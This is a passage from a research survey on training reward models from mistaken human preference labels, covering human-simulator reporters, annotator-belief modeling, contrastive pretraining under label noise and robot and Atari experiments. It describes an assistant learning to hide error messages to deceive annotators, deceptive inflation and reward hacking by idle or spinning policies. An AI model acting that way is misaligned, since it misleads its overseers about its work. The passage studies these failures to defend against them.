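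Better labels rule out some reporters that simulate a human observer, but not all of them. Christiano and colleagues consider having a person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label what really happened. In the coding example, the programmer who wrote the empty tests would label the pair. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would fit these labels poorly. But one that simulates a more thorough person, who checks for every trick a human could think of, would still fit all the labels and fail only on tricks beyond human understanding.

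Another idea is to penalize complicated reporters, since translating a few concepts should be simpler than simulating a person. This fails if the predictor represents the world very differently from people, because the translation can become arbitrarily complicated while the simulated person stays the same size. The predictor may also already contain a good model of human behavior, which the reporter could reuse with little added complexity.

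Pretraining on human text makes that reuse more likely. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues (2023) trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones to simulate people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They warn that future models will probably represent human behavior very clearly, which could make human errors easier to imitate than the weak models' errors were in their experiments. Encouraging results with weak models as supervisors may therefore overstate how well a strong model would ignore human supervisors' errors.

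The vault argument shows that a network could fit human labels without using the intended feature, but not how often this would happen. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case, so they reject a method once they find one plausible situation in which it fails. Experiments are needed to find out which feature a particular network would use.

More data of the same kind would not remove the problem. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations. Even then, working out what the person wants would require a model of their mistakes, to separate the choices that reflect their goals from those that don't. Predictive accuracy, the usual test of a model, cannot identify these mistakes, because a perfectly accurate model of the person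 reproduces them too. Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

### Removing the labels that favor the simulator

Some proposals are meant to keep training from selecting the annotators' verdicts. Leong suggested temporarily removing the concepts for what people say, which might be easier to identify than human values, though he did not expect this to work. It would require features that separate what people say from what they value, and a theorem by Locatello and colleagues implies that unlabeled data alone cannot guarantee such features.

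Christiano and colleagues suggest looking for the labels that lead the model to learn the simulator. If training already leans toward the intended feature, a few mistaken labels may be responsible. Influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a model's behavior, could help find them. In the coding example, a developer could take some new pairs on which "works" and "looks tested" disagree, trace the model's choices back to the 40 separating pairs, and then run the programs in those pairs or discard their labels.

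Like Wentworth's argument, this approach needs the right feature to have a head start. The developer must also know of some cases where the two features disagree. The approach would fail if annotators favored empty tests so often that their mistakes no longer stood out, or if nobody could recognize those mistakes on a second look.

### Modeling what annotators see and believe

A different reply keeps the mistaken labels and tries to interpret them correctly. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, assume that annotators judge what they believe happened. An annotator sees an observation o, such as a log file, and gives a probability B(s | o) to each course of events s that might lie behind it. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward of each behavior then becomes its expected reward under those beliefs:

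P(o preferred to o′) = σ(expected reward given o − expected reward given o′).

Standard training ignores B. When each course of events always produces the same observation, it learns, given unlimited comparisons, how good the behavior looks to the annotator. In one example, an AI assistant installs two software packages and can hide error messages. If the log does not mention the second package, the annotator may believe either that the assistant never tried to install it or that the installation failed and the assistant hid the error. An annotator who thinks a hidden error is unlikely will prefer this log to one that shows an error, and the assistant learns to hide errors.

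Lang and colleagues prove that a policy that looks best to annotators but is not optimal must have at least one of two faults, compared with an optimal policy. The first, deceptive inflation, is leading annotators to overestimate the policy's results more. The second, overjustification, is achieving less while leading annotators to underestimate the results less. For example, an assistant overjustifies if it prints long logs that nobody wants, to prove that an installation succeeded.

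A developer who knows B can train with the corrected formula. Lang and colleagues tested this in four versions of two small installation tasks, using a simulated annotator whose beliefs they specified. Standard training found the best policy in none of the four, and training with the belief model found it in three. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because several reward functions with different best policies fit the annotator's choices. The reward model learned from exact choice probabilities, so the experiment did not test whether the correction still works when labels are randomly flipped. They also prove that small errors in B cause only small errors in the inferred reward, if the correct B would determine that reward uniquely.

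People do not assign probabilities to complete courses of events, however. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs in terms of features. Each behavior has true features, φ_true, and the features that the annotator believes it has, φ_believed. The same weights apply to both:

annotator's score = w·φ_believed, true reward = w·φ_true.

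A developer would fit w to the labels using the believed features, and then score new behavior using the true ones.

In the coding example, suppose annotators value a working program at 2 and do not care about test files in themselves. They think the working program, which has no tests, has a 50% chance of working, and the broken program, which has empty tests, has a 90% chance. The broken program then looks better to them by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and 69% of them choose it. Standard training would therefore reward test files. If training modeled the annotators' beliefs correctly, the same labels would be consistent with a weight of 2 on working code and none on test files, and the reward model would score the working program 2 points higher.

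But the annotators might instead like test files themselves, since tests make later changes easier. If test files and the belief that a program works always occur together, no number of labels can separate these explanations. The developer needs programs where only one is present, such as some that annotators have run. The developer must also learn what annotators believe from something other than the labels, which is Christiano's point about mistakes.

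Lang and Forré give a related example in which an annotator overlooks a security vulnerability in a program. If annotators never notice a vulnerability in any program, their feedback is compatible with any weight on that feature, including one that rewards vulnerabilities. Adding one program whose vulnerability they notice is enough to determine the weight, even though they still misjudge the program whose vulnerability they missed. Annotators can therefore be wrong about many cases, as long as the developer knows what they believed and their beliefs vary enough to determine the weight of every feature that matters.

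Lang and Forré propose using a pretrained model twice to obtain both sets of features. Its internal state when given the full behavior would serve as φ_true, and its internal state when given only what the annotator saw would serve as φ_believed. If annotators lack skill rather than information, the developer could prompt the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. This approach benefits from the model's ability to represent human beliefs, which is also what makes the human simulator a danger.

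The proposal requires the pretrained features to contain every concept that annotators care about, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The same features must also encode both the belief that a program works and the fact that it works. Lang and Forré call the idea preliminary and did not test it. They note that a model's internal state can sometimes reveal that a statement is false even when the model asserts it. A prompt might therefore change what the model writes without changing its features. In that case, φ_believed would still contain the truth that annotators missed, and the correction would fail.

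Comparisons also provide less information than the numerical scores the main theory assumes. They determine the annotator's scores only up to a constant, and with a pretrained model's unnormalized features, that unknown constant can affect the ranking of true rewards. If fine-tuning lets the labels change the features behind φ_believed, the fitted weights may no longer mean the same thing when applied to φ_true, so the method is best suited to frozen features.

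## Image classification experiments with corrupted labels

Image classification provides the most direct tests of whether learning features without labels protects against wrong labels. Researchers can take a dataset with correct labels, corrupt a chosen share of them, and train a network with and without an earlier stage that uses no labels. Most use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, or CIFAR-100, which has the same number in 100 classes. Both datasets also have 10,000 test images with correct labels.

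### Contrastive learning

The unlabeled stage in most of these experiments is contrastive learning, which trains a network to match altered copies of the same image. SimCLR, a widely used version, makes two copies of every image in a batch and changes each at random by cropping it, shifting its colors and blurring it. An encoder turns each copy into features, and a small additional network turns the features into a vector z. If i and j are copies of the same image, their loss is

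loss = −log [ e^(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ e^(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ].

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, and k runs over every copy in the batch except i. The temperature τ controls how much the most similar copies dominate the sum. The loss falls when copies of the same image get similar vectors and copies of different images get dissimilar ones. After this training, researchers discard the extra network, attach a classification head to the encoder and train on the labels.

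### Randomly corrupted labels

By 2021, several training methods could limit the influence of wrong labels, but many failed when most labels were wrong. Ghosh and Lan (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Improves Model Robustness Under Label Noise*, asked whether the wrong labels themselves caused these failures, or whether the networks had too few correct labels to learn good features. They trained a network with SimCLR on the images alone, then fine-tuned all its weights on corrupted labels. They corrupted the labels by replacing between 20% and 95% of them with a random class, which could be the correct one.

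With 90% of the CIFAR-10 labels replaced, ordinary training after SimCLR reached 82.9% accuracy, compared with 42.7% for training from random weights. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 52.1% and 10.1%. These gaps are large, though part of the difference may be because the results without pretraining came from earlier papers that used a smaller network. Methods designed for noisy labels also improved with pretraining. The accuracy of one that learns how much weight to give each example rose from 25.8% to 90.2% on CIFAR-10. This suggests that poor features caused much of the low accuracy without pretraining.

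Labels with this much noise still contain a usable signal. When 90% of CIFAR-10 labels are replaced at random, 19% of the images in each class have the correct label and 9% have any particular wrong one. If the features already group similar images together, the head only has to learn the most common label in each group.

### Why the head fits correct labels first

*Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness against Label Noise* (Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) turns this intuition into a theorem. The theorem uses a matrix in which each row holds the features of one of the n training images. This matrix is a sum of separate patterns across the images, and each pattern has a singular value that measures how strongly the features vary along it. For example, one pattern might be high for cats and low for everything else.

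The theorem assumes that each class consists of one or more sub-classes, such as apples and oranges within the class "fruit". Within a sub-class, all pairs of altered copies must be equally likely to come from the same original image, up to a small tolerance δ. Copies from different sub-classes must be much less likely to do so, by a factor of at most ξ. The feature matrix then has one large singular value for each sub-class, and the remaining singular values sum to order √δ + ξ. The correct labels lie largely along the patterns with large singular values.

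Xue and colleagues then train a linear head on these features, using squared error and a penalty β on large weights. Such a head reproduces a fraction

s² / (s² + β)

of whatever part of the labels lies along a pattern with singular value s. If β is 0.1, that is 91% when s is 1 and about 2% when s is 0.05. The head therefore fits the correct labels almost completely. Random errors are unrelated to the sub-classes and spread over all n possible patterns. With 50,000 images and ten sub-classes, only 0.02% of their variance falls along the ten patterns that the head fits well.

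In the ideal case, this amounts to a vote within each sub-class. If the sub-classes are equally large and the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other classes, the head recovers every correct label as long as fewer than (K − 1)/K of the labels are wrong, where K is the number of classes. The limit is 90% for ten classes and 50% for two. If all the wrong labels in a sub-class are the same, the limit is 50% for any number of classes. Above that limit, the head gives the whole sub-class the wrong label.

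The guarantee applies to frozen features. When Xue and colleagues trained the whole network on the noisy labels, pretraining only delayed it from memorizing the wrong ones. They therefore combined pretraining with three methods for noisy labels: one trains on a subset of examples that appear to be correctly labeled, another blends pairs of images and their labels, and the third pulls the network's predictions toward its earlier ones. With 80% random errors, they report that pretraining improved accuracy by an average of 27.18 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 15.58 on CIFAR-100. The accuracies they list give slightly different averages, 28.8 and 14.7. With 20% errors, the gain on CIFAR-10 was only about one point.

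After pretraining, a network with 46 times as many parameters reached 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 80% label errors, compared with 74.8% for the smaller network. The theory predicts an improvement, because larger networks can reduce the contrastive loss further. But the comparison did not include a large network without pretraining, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from size alone.

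### Human labeling errors

Random errors are the easiest kind to remove by voting. Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025), in *Pre-Train To Gain*, also used CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which have the same images but use labels from human annotators, including their mistakes. They compared training from random weights with training after SimCLR pretraining on the same images. In both cases, training on the labels updated all the network's weights. The table shows accuracy on correctly labeled test images.

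| Training labels | From random weights | After SimCLR | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, correct | 83.3% | 88.6% | 5.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% random errors | 73.0% | 82.8% | 9.8 |
| CIFAR-10, about 40% human errors | 72.7% | 78.7% | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-100, correct | 56.2% | 59.4% | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% random errors | 41.4% | 50.4% | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-100, about 40% human errors | 43.9% | 47.6% | 3.7 |

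Pretraining improved accuracy in every case, but it made the network only slightly more resistant to human errors. On CIFAR-10, random errors lowered accuracy by 10.3 points without pretraining and 5.9 with it, while human errors lowered it by 10.5 and 9.9. The comparison is approximate, because pretraining lasted 50 passes over the images in the runs with human errors and 100 in the others. However, Szczecina and colleagues found that most of the benefit came within the first 50.

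A likely reason is that people confuse similar images, so their errors concentrate on particular groups of images and favor particular wrong classes. Ghosh and Lan simulated such confusion on CIFAR-100 by changing labels to a related class. With 40% of labels changed this way, ordinary training after SimCLR pretraining reached 54.3% accuracy, compared with 67.9% when they replaced 50% of labels at random. An existing method for noisy labels reached 73.7% on the same kind of confusion without pretraining.

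The choice of images for pretraining also mattered. Szczecina and colleagues compared SimCLR on the CIFAR-10 images with a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. With correct labels, the two performed about equally well. With 80% random label errors, SimCLR reached 57.2%, the ImageNet network 33.7%, and a network trained from random weights 27.3%. But on an object-outlining task with only about 1,500 training images, ImageNet pretraining was much better than SimCLR alone, and using both in sequence worked best.

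The same study includes a small test of freezing, using satellite images and DINOv2, a network that other researchers had pretrained without labels on a large separate collection of images. Making 40% of the labels randomly wrong lowered accuracy by 1.9 percentage points with frozen features and 3.8 with full fine-tuning. But the frozen features were less accurate with correct labels, so the two methods ended almost level, at 92.6% and 92.9%.

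### Features that contrastive learning leaves out

A network can match altered copies of an image without learning everything a later task needs. In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) placed two handwritten digits on a blank canvas, one always 20 pixels wide and the other ranging from 20 to 80 pixels. They trained a network on these images with SimCLR, then fitted a linear classifier to its frozen features, using correctly labeled images of one digit at a time.

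When both digits were 20 pixels wide, the classifier recognized the small digit 98.7% of the time. Accuracy fell to 87.5% when the other digit was 50 pixels wide and to 24.9% at 60 pixels, close to the 16.6% of an untrained network. The large digit remained easy to recognize throughout. A network trained with labels recognized the small digit at least 99% of the time at every size. The images therefore contained the necessary information, but contrastive learning had failed to keep it, a problem researchers call feature suppression.

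In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues added a few random bits to each image as extra channels, identical in both copies. Eight such bits have 256 combinations, so in a batch of 1,024 images only about four share any one combination. An encoder can use the bits to rule out nearly all the other images, so training does little to make it learn from the picture itself. A few bits were enough to ruin the features for recognizing what the images showed. *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) reports a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where a distinctive watermark in the corner of each image quickly brought the SimCLR loss close to zero.

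Developers usually prevent this by altering the features the encoder should ignore. Random color shifts, for example, make color less useful for matching, which favors features related to the type of object. Developers have to know in advance which features are distractions, so the unlabeled stage still depends on their judgment.

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, prove that better optimization cannot solve the problem in general. In their idealized setting, where features are independent and uniformly distributed, an encoder can achieve the lowest possible loss whether it captures or discards any given feature. They also trained 33 encoders on images that varied in color, shape and texture. Encoders with lower loss tended to represent color better and shape and texture worse.

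When the matching task was made harder, the encoder captured shape and texture better but color worse. Robinson and colleagues then proposed weakening, during training, whichever features the encoder currently relies on, which improved all three. The gain was less than one point on a set of ordinary photographs with 100 classes. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026) addresses feature suppression in leukemia diagnosis and defines it relative to the features that a particular task needs.

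### Biases that survive fine-tuning

Pretraining can also give a network features that it should not use. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet and trained a network on the result. They then adapted it to other tasks using images without the square. Adding the square to test images still caused errors, more often when they had frozen the features than when they had trained the whole network.

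They next tried to correct the bias by adding the square at random to images of every class in the new task, so that it no longer predicted the class. This worked with full fine-tuning but not with frozen features. A linear model illustrates why the new data must contain the square. Each training step changes the weights only in directions that occur in the training examples, so if the square never appears in them, its weight keeps its pretrained value.

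Biases that were less artificial also persisted. Salman and colleagues trained a network to tell old faces from young ones on data in which most old faces were men's and most young faces were women's. They then retrained it on 10,000 faces balanced by age and gender. Even when they retrained every layer, the network remained more sensitive to gender than one pretrained on balanced data.

Wang and Russakovsky (2023) are more optimistic in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They pretrained one network to classify gender and others to classify less gendered attributes, then fine-tuned all layers of each to detect attributes such as earrings or bags under the eyes. With 1,024 fine-tuning images, the gender network's results were more biased than the other networks' for 4 of 11 attributes. The difference disappeared at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under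 the eyes. Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they froze layers. Freezing layers cannot be the whole explanation, since the gender bias in the age experiment also survived full fine-tuning. Another possible reason is that the age network had learned the unwanted link between gender and age directly during pretraining.

Biases also don't always pass on in a predictable way. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) froze ten image encoders with different levels of social bias and trained a small network to connect each to the same language model. They found no statistically significant correlation between an encoder's bias and the bias of the finished system, but with only ten encoders, the study could have missed moderate effects. The connected representations had also become more alike, which suggests that even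 a small trainable part can change how a system uses frozen features.

An unwanted feature can also persist through fine-tuning without clearly affecting the output. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) describes a component of an ImageNet-pretrained network that focused on text in the corner of chest X-rays instead of the lungs. It did so in 123 of 200 images, and still did in 121 of those after full fine-tuning. They argue that fitting the labels did not require unlearning this, because such text can indicate the hospital and therefore how common a disease is. But when they switched off the same component in two separately trained classifiers, predictions changed about as often for unaffected images as for affected ones. The experiment therefore does not establish that the feature caused wrong diagnoses.

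Most of these bias experiments used labels or captions in pretraining, so they do not show which biases a purely unlabeled stage would create. They are more informative about the second stage, where labels can correct an unwanted feature only if the feature varies in the labeled data and the labels contradict it. The correction is more reliable when the features can change during that stage.

### From image classes to better and worse responses

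The noise rates in these experiments do not translate directly to preference labels, which have only two values. Replacing half of the labels at random makes about 45% of all labels wrong when there are ten classes, but 25% when there are two. The results with 40% or 50% noise on CIFAR-10 are therefore a better guide to a preference dataset with 25% random flips than the larger gains at 80% or 90%.

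Feature suppression may be less severe in language models, which learn by predicting text instead of matching altered copies of the same input. When Chen and colleagues added random bits to images, feature suppression was much less severe in a generative model, which learns to reproduce its input, than in SimCLR.

Images and responses differ most in how they cluster. Photographs of trucks resemble each other more than they resemble photographs of birds, so grouping similar images can largely separate the classes before any labels are used. Responses may instead group by topic, language or format. Two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star would probably fall into the same group even if only one is correct.

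Taking the difference between two responses' features removes much of what they share, including the topic, but the strongest remaining patterns could still be length or style. If quality corresponds to a pattern with a small singular value, the penalty that filters out random errors will filter out quality too. In the example above, with s = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the head would learn about 2% of the quality pattern. Reducing the penalty to 0.001 would raise that to about 71%, but the head would then also fit the same share of any random error along equally strong patterns.

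## Robot and game experiments with features learned from unlabeled trajectories

In robot and game experiments, researchers can test a reward model by training a policy on its scores and measuring how well the policy performs the real task. In most of these experiments, a program supplies the preference labels from a known true reward, so researchers can control the labels' error rate.

### Frozen features in Atari games

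Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, come close to separating the two stages completely. Their method, Bayesian REX, starts from 12 recordings of mediocre play in each of five Atari games. A network compresses each moment of play, shown as four successive frames, into 64 features. It learns from four self-supervised tasks:

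- Inverse dynamics: predict the player's action from the features of two successive moments. This requires information only about what the player controls.
- Forward dynamics: predict the features of the next moment from the current features and the action.
- Temporal distance: estimate how many steps separate two moments of the same recording, which favors features that track progress.
- Autoencoding: reconstruct the frames from the features, which encourages the network to keep something of everything on the screen.

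Bayesian REX then freezes the features and gives each state s the reward w·φ(s). A trajectory's total reward is w·Φ, where Φ is the sum of its feature vectors. Bayesian REX computes Φ once per trajectory, so testing a new w takes almost no time.

The method samples many values of the weights w instead of looking for a single best one. It starts from random weights of length 1. At each step, it changes the weights slightly, rescales them to length 1 and computes how probable they make the preference labels under the Bradley-Terry model. It moves to the new weights if they make the labels more probable, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new value to the old one. Over many steps, it visits weights more often the more probable they make the labels. A laptop produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes.

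Twelve recordings give 66 pairs, but the labels depend on w only through differences between the 12 values of Φ, which span at most 11 directions. The labels provide no information about w in the other 53 directions, so the sampled weights vary almost freely there. Averaging the samples largely cancels this arbitrary variation. That may be why a policy trained on the average reward scored 488 in the racing game Enduro, while one trained on the most probable reward scored 135.

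The separation is incomplete because the network also learned from the comparisons before Brown and colleagues froze it. To see how much this mattered, they trained the features in three ways and fitted w to the same labels each time. The table shows the true game scores of policies trained on the average reward. The last column takes its scores from the study's main results because the appendix swaps the scores for the average and the most probable reward.

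| Game | Best recording | Features from comparisons only | Features from self-supervised tasks only | Features from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,817 | 180 | 5,505 |
| Breakout | 32 | 390 | 360 | 391 |
| Enduro | 84 | 473 | 0 | 488 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 675 | 674 | 735 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,482 | 391 | 1,119 |

In three of the five games, features learned without the comparisons led to worse play than the best recording. These features either lacked something the score depends on or encoded it in a form that a weighted sum could not use. Adding the self-supervised tasks to the comparisons helped a lot only in Beam Rider. These results are fairly strong evidence against learning features entirely without comparisons when unlabeled behavior is scarce. More varied recordings might have produced better features, and Brown and colleagues suggest adding exploratory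 play.

The labels ranked the recordings by their true scores, so the experiment did not test label noise. Sampling over w would not necessarily protect against wrong labels. In Beam Rider, the average predicted totals of four policies of increasing skill ranged from 17 to 58. If one recording's predicted total is 10 higher than another's, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of about 1 in 22,000 that the label will favor the lower one. A single such error would therefore count heavily against weights that rank the recordings correctly.

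Sampling reward weights can help detect reward hacking. A Beam Rider policy that did nothing survived until the emulator timed out after 99,994 steps. It scored zero, but its average predicted total reward was 103, higher than that of any policy that played. However, its predicted totals varied widely across the sampled weights, and their 5th percentile was −1,557, compared with 32 for the best of the four policies that played.

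The warning was less reliable in other games. In Breakout, the 5th percentile of the predicted total was −370 for a policy that scored 401 points and 1 for a policy that never released the ball. In Seaquest, the 5th percentile was high even for a policy that did nothing. Adding one ranked recording of each Breakout policy and one of the idle Seaquest policy corrected these errors. A few labels were enough because the frozen features already distinguished the behaviors. If two behaviors had identical features, however, every sample would give them the same predicted total.

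### Predicting motion between rounds of labeling

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues alternate between the two kinds of learning in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*. In their method, REED, an encoder turns a robot's state and action into features, and a small additional network uses these features to predict the encoding of the next state. One version trains the prediction to match the actual next encoding. A contrastive version also trains the prediction to match that encoding better than it matches the encodings of other states.

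Before each round of labeling, REED trains the encoder on all the transitions the policy has experienced so far. It then fits the reward model to the preference labels, and this step can also change the encoder. The labels indirectly influence the unlabeled data as well, because they shape the policy that generates it.

Metcalf and colleagues compared REED with PEBBLE, an earlier method whose reward model learns from labels alone. Both methods received 50 error-free labels from a program. When a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk (quadruped-walk), REED reached 83% of the performance of a policy trained on the true reward, and PEBBLE reached 38%. For a two-legged robot (walker-walk), the figures were 66% and 21%. These percentages average performance over all of training, so they reflect how fast each method learned as well as how good its final policy was.

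According to the study's abstract, 50 labels with REED match 500 with existing methods on these two tasks and on cheetah-run, in which a robot learns to run. By the same measure, the detailed results support this only for quadruped-walk, where PEBBLE reached 56% with 500 labels. On walker-walk, REED needed 100 labels to pass PEBBLE's 74%, still only a fifth as many as PEBBLE used. On cheetah-run, REED needed about as many labels as PEBBLE to reach PEBBLE's 86%.

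Learning to predict motion helped more than learning to match altered copies of an image, the approach behind most of the image classification results. On walker-walk, with reward models trained on images and 1,000 labels, policies reached 11% without a self-supervised task, 46% with image matching and between 61% and 68% with REED.

Whether predicting motion helped is less clear for the robot-arm tasks. REED's reward network processes the state and the action separately before combining them, and Metcalf and colleagues also tested this design without the prediction task. On the button-pressing task, the design alone did better than REED at all four label counts. With 2,500 labels, it reached 58%, compared with 49% for REED and 37% for PEBBLE. But on the two walking tasks, the design alone brought little or no improvement.

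Successive states in the arm tasks look very similar, which makes the next one easy to predict. The version of REED that only matched the next state's encoding often gave every state the same encoding, which gives a low loss without capturing anything useful.

### Random flips reduced REED's advantage

Metcalf and colleagues also used labeling programs that made mistakes. One reversed 10% of the labels at random. Another drew its labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, so its errors fell mainly on close pairs. Each cell shows PEBBLE's result, then contrastive REED's, as a percentage of performance with the true reward.

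| Task and number of labels | No errors | 10% random flips | Errors mainly on close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk, 50 | 21 → 62 | 22 → 44 | 18 → 54 |
| Walker-walk, 500 | 74 → 90 | 61 → 81 | 69 → 88 |
| Quadruped-walk, 50 | 38 → 83 | 40 → 49 | 36 → 62 |
| Quadruped-walk, 500 | 56 → 110 | 48 → 64 | 48 → 85 |
| Cheetah-run, 50 | 35 → 70 | 26 → 51 | 24 → 66 |
| Cheetah-run, 500 | 86 → 94 | 84 → 72 | 71 → 82 |

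REED's average lead was 33 points without errors, 13 with random flips and about 28 with errors on close pairs. The other version of REED had its largest and smallest leads in the same conditions. For random flips, these figures do not support Metcalf and colleagues' conclusion that the benefits are especially large when labels contain errors. Learning to predict motion did not make the reward model more resistant to wrong labels, but it usually improved the result, and REED still did better in five of the six comparisons with flips.

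Szczecina and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-10, where pretraining helped more after they randomly corrupted 40% of the labels. One possible reason is that wrong labels could alter REED's encoder as well as its reward head. They also affected the policy, and therefore the trajectories available for the next round of both kinds of learning. The study did not include a version with frozen features, which would help separate these effects. The differences between individual cells are also uncertain because results varied considerably across the ten runs behind each figure.

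### Adding an assumption about what is bad

In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2024) assume that random behavior is bad. Their method, SDP, collects 50,000 transitions from a policy that acts at random and gives each one the lowest possible reward. The reward model trains on these invented labels before it trains on any preferences. The policy also trains on them and then explores briefly, so that annotators do not start by comparing random behavior.

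Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to four existing methods on nine simulated robot tasks. With error-free labels from a program, SDP significantly improved learning speed or final performance in 23 of the 36 combinations of method and task, and did not significantly worsen any. Because SDP changes both the reward model and the policy's early training, this comparison does not show how much of the gain came from better features.

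SDP assumes that random behavior is bad, so it is not purely unsupervised. This assumption is nearly always true for a robot learning to run. SDP would be less suitable for a task in which random behavior often includes something valuable, such as keeping away from a person. The invented labels would then contain a systematic error that the later preferences would have to correct.

Another method, Similarity as Reward Alignment (SARA; Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025), learns a representation of the trajectories that annotators preferred and rewards new behavior for resembling them. Combining many preferred trajectories should dilute the effect of randomly flipped labels, but not of a bias that annotators share. SARA needs preference labels to learn its representation, so it lacks the separation between feature learning and labels that protects two-stage training from label errors.

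### Accurate comparisons and bad behavior

A reward model can predict comparisons accurately and still lead to the wrong behavior. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 error-free comparisons for each of three simulated tasks. A robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm.

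| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In every task, the learned reward gave a higher score to the policy trained on it than to the successful policy. Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification. Policy training had pushed the robot into situations that the comparisons did not cover, where the reward model's scores were wrong.

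The reaching arm, for example, learned to fold up and spin. Higher speeds were slightly correlated with higher rewards in the training data, and spinning produced speeds far beyond those in the data. The arm performed much better when Tien and colleagues removed inputs that do not affect the true reward, such as joint angles and speeds. Its performance got worse as they left more of these inputs in.

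Removing distractors did not help with feeding, because the main problem involved a relevant input. Nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to favor movement toward the back of the head instead of a short distance to the mouth. The robot could get a higher reward by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the head.

Tien and colleagues also hid information about the food from the reward model. The robot then brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. A policy with the same restricted view succeeded 99.0% of the time when trained on the true reward, so only the reward model needed to observe the food. A learned representation that left out the food could cause the same failure. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because the reward model with full information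 led to 97.3% success here but only 60.3% in the main feeding experiment.

Even rare label errors made misidentification worse. In one test, an annotator following the Bradley-Terry formula mislabeled fewer than 3% of pairs. These errors barely changed accuracy on new comparisons but led to much worse policies. In the feeding task, the researchers measured how far policy training moved the robot away from the situations in the comparisons. Label errors raised this measure from 4.7 to 13.2 with distractors present, but only from 7.0 to 8.0 without them.

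This supports the theoretical argument that a small set of relevant features limits the damage from noise. However, the effect did not hold in the reaching task with the largest dataset, where label errors slightly reduced the measure.

Scratching required the robot to touch a new spot near the itch without pressing too hard. The reward model received the necessary positions and forces but did not learn to combine them. Performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues added one input recording whether the robot had scratched successfully. The reward models in these experiments had no earlier stage for learning this combination, and such a stage could have helped.

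### What predicting motion leaves out

Features that predict motion suit tasks such as walking, where the reward depends on how the body moves. They are less suitable when people care about something that does not affect motion. For example, people would prefer that a household robot carrying a glass of water across a desk avoid an open laptop, but the robot's arm moves the same way whether or not the laptop is beneath it.

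An encoder trained like REED's could omit the laptop. It predicts its own encoding of the next state, so information missing from both encodings causes no prediction error. Inverse dynamics training doesn't require the laptop either, because the arm's action can be predicted without it. An autoencoder is penalized for omitting the laptop, but only slightly if the laptop covers few pixels. In Bayesian REX's 84 by 84 pixel frames, a 4 by 4 pixel object makes up about 0.2% of the image. In Space Invaders, Brown and colleagues noticed that the reconstructed images tended to leave out the player's ship, though they think the features probably still encoded it.

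If frozen features leave out the laptop, preference labels cannot add it. Labels can add it with REED, but this is unlikely when the method is designed to use few labels. Suppose that 3 of 50 pairs (6%) differ in whether the glass passes over the laptop. If each of those three labels has a 25% chance of being wrong, the majority will favor the wrong route about 16% of the time. Even if all three are correct, the encoder still has to learn to recognize a laptop from three examples.

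Training features to predict motion can also preserve ones that mislead the reward model. A robot's joint speed helps predict its next position, so a good dynamics model must represent it. In the reaching task, joint speed was one of the distractors that led the arm to spin. A linear head on dynamics features could learn the same false connection if it appeared in the comparisons.

Developers can instead ask people which properties matter. SIRL, proposed by Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), does this by asking people which behaviors are similar before asking which is better. According to Metcalf and colleagues, SIRL trains the reward model to give similar features to behaviors that people consider similar. If people say that a route over the laptop differs from one beside it, the features have to represent that difference, even though the arm's motion is the same.

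Metcalf and colleagues consider it a drawback that the additional answers take people's time. The answers can also contain errors. An annotator who fails to notice the laptop when comparing two routes will probably also call them similar, and the features would then omit the laptop. SIRL should protect better against errors that affect only judgments of quality, such as a preference for fast movements that look impressive, because an annotator with that bias could still say correctly which movements are alike.

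### Noise that a filter cannot recognize

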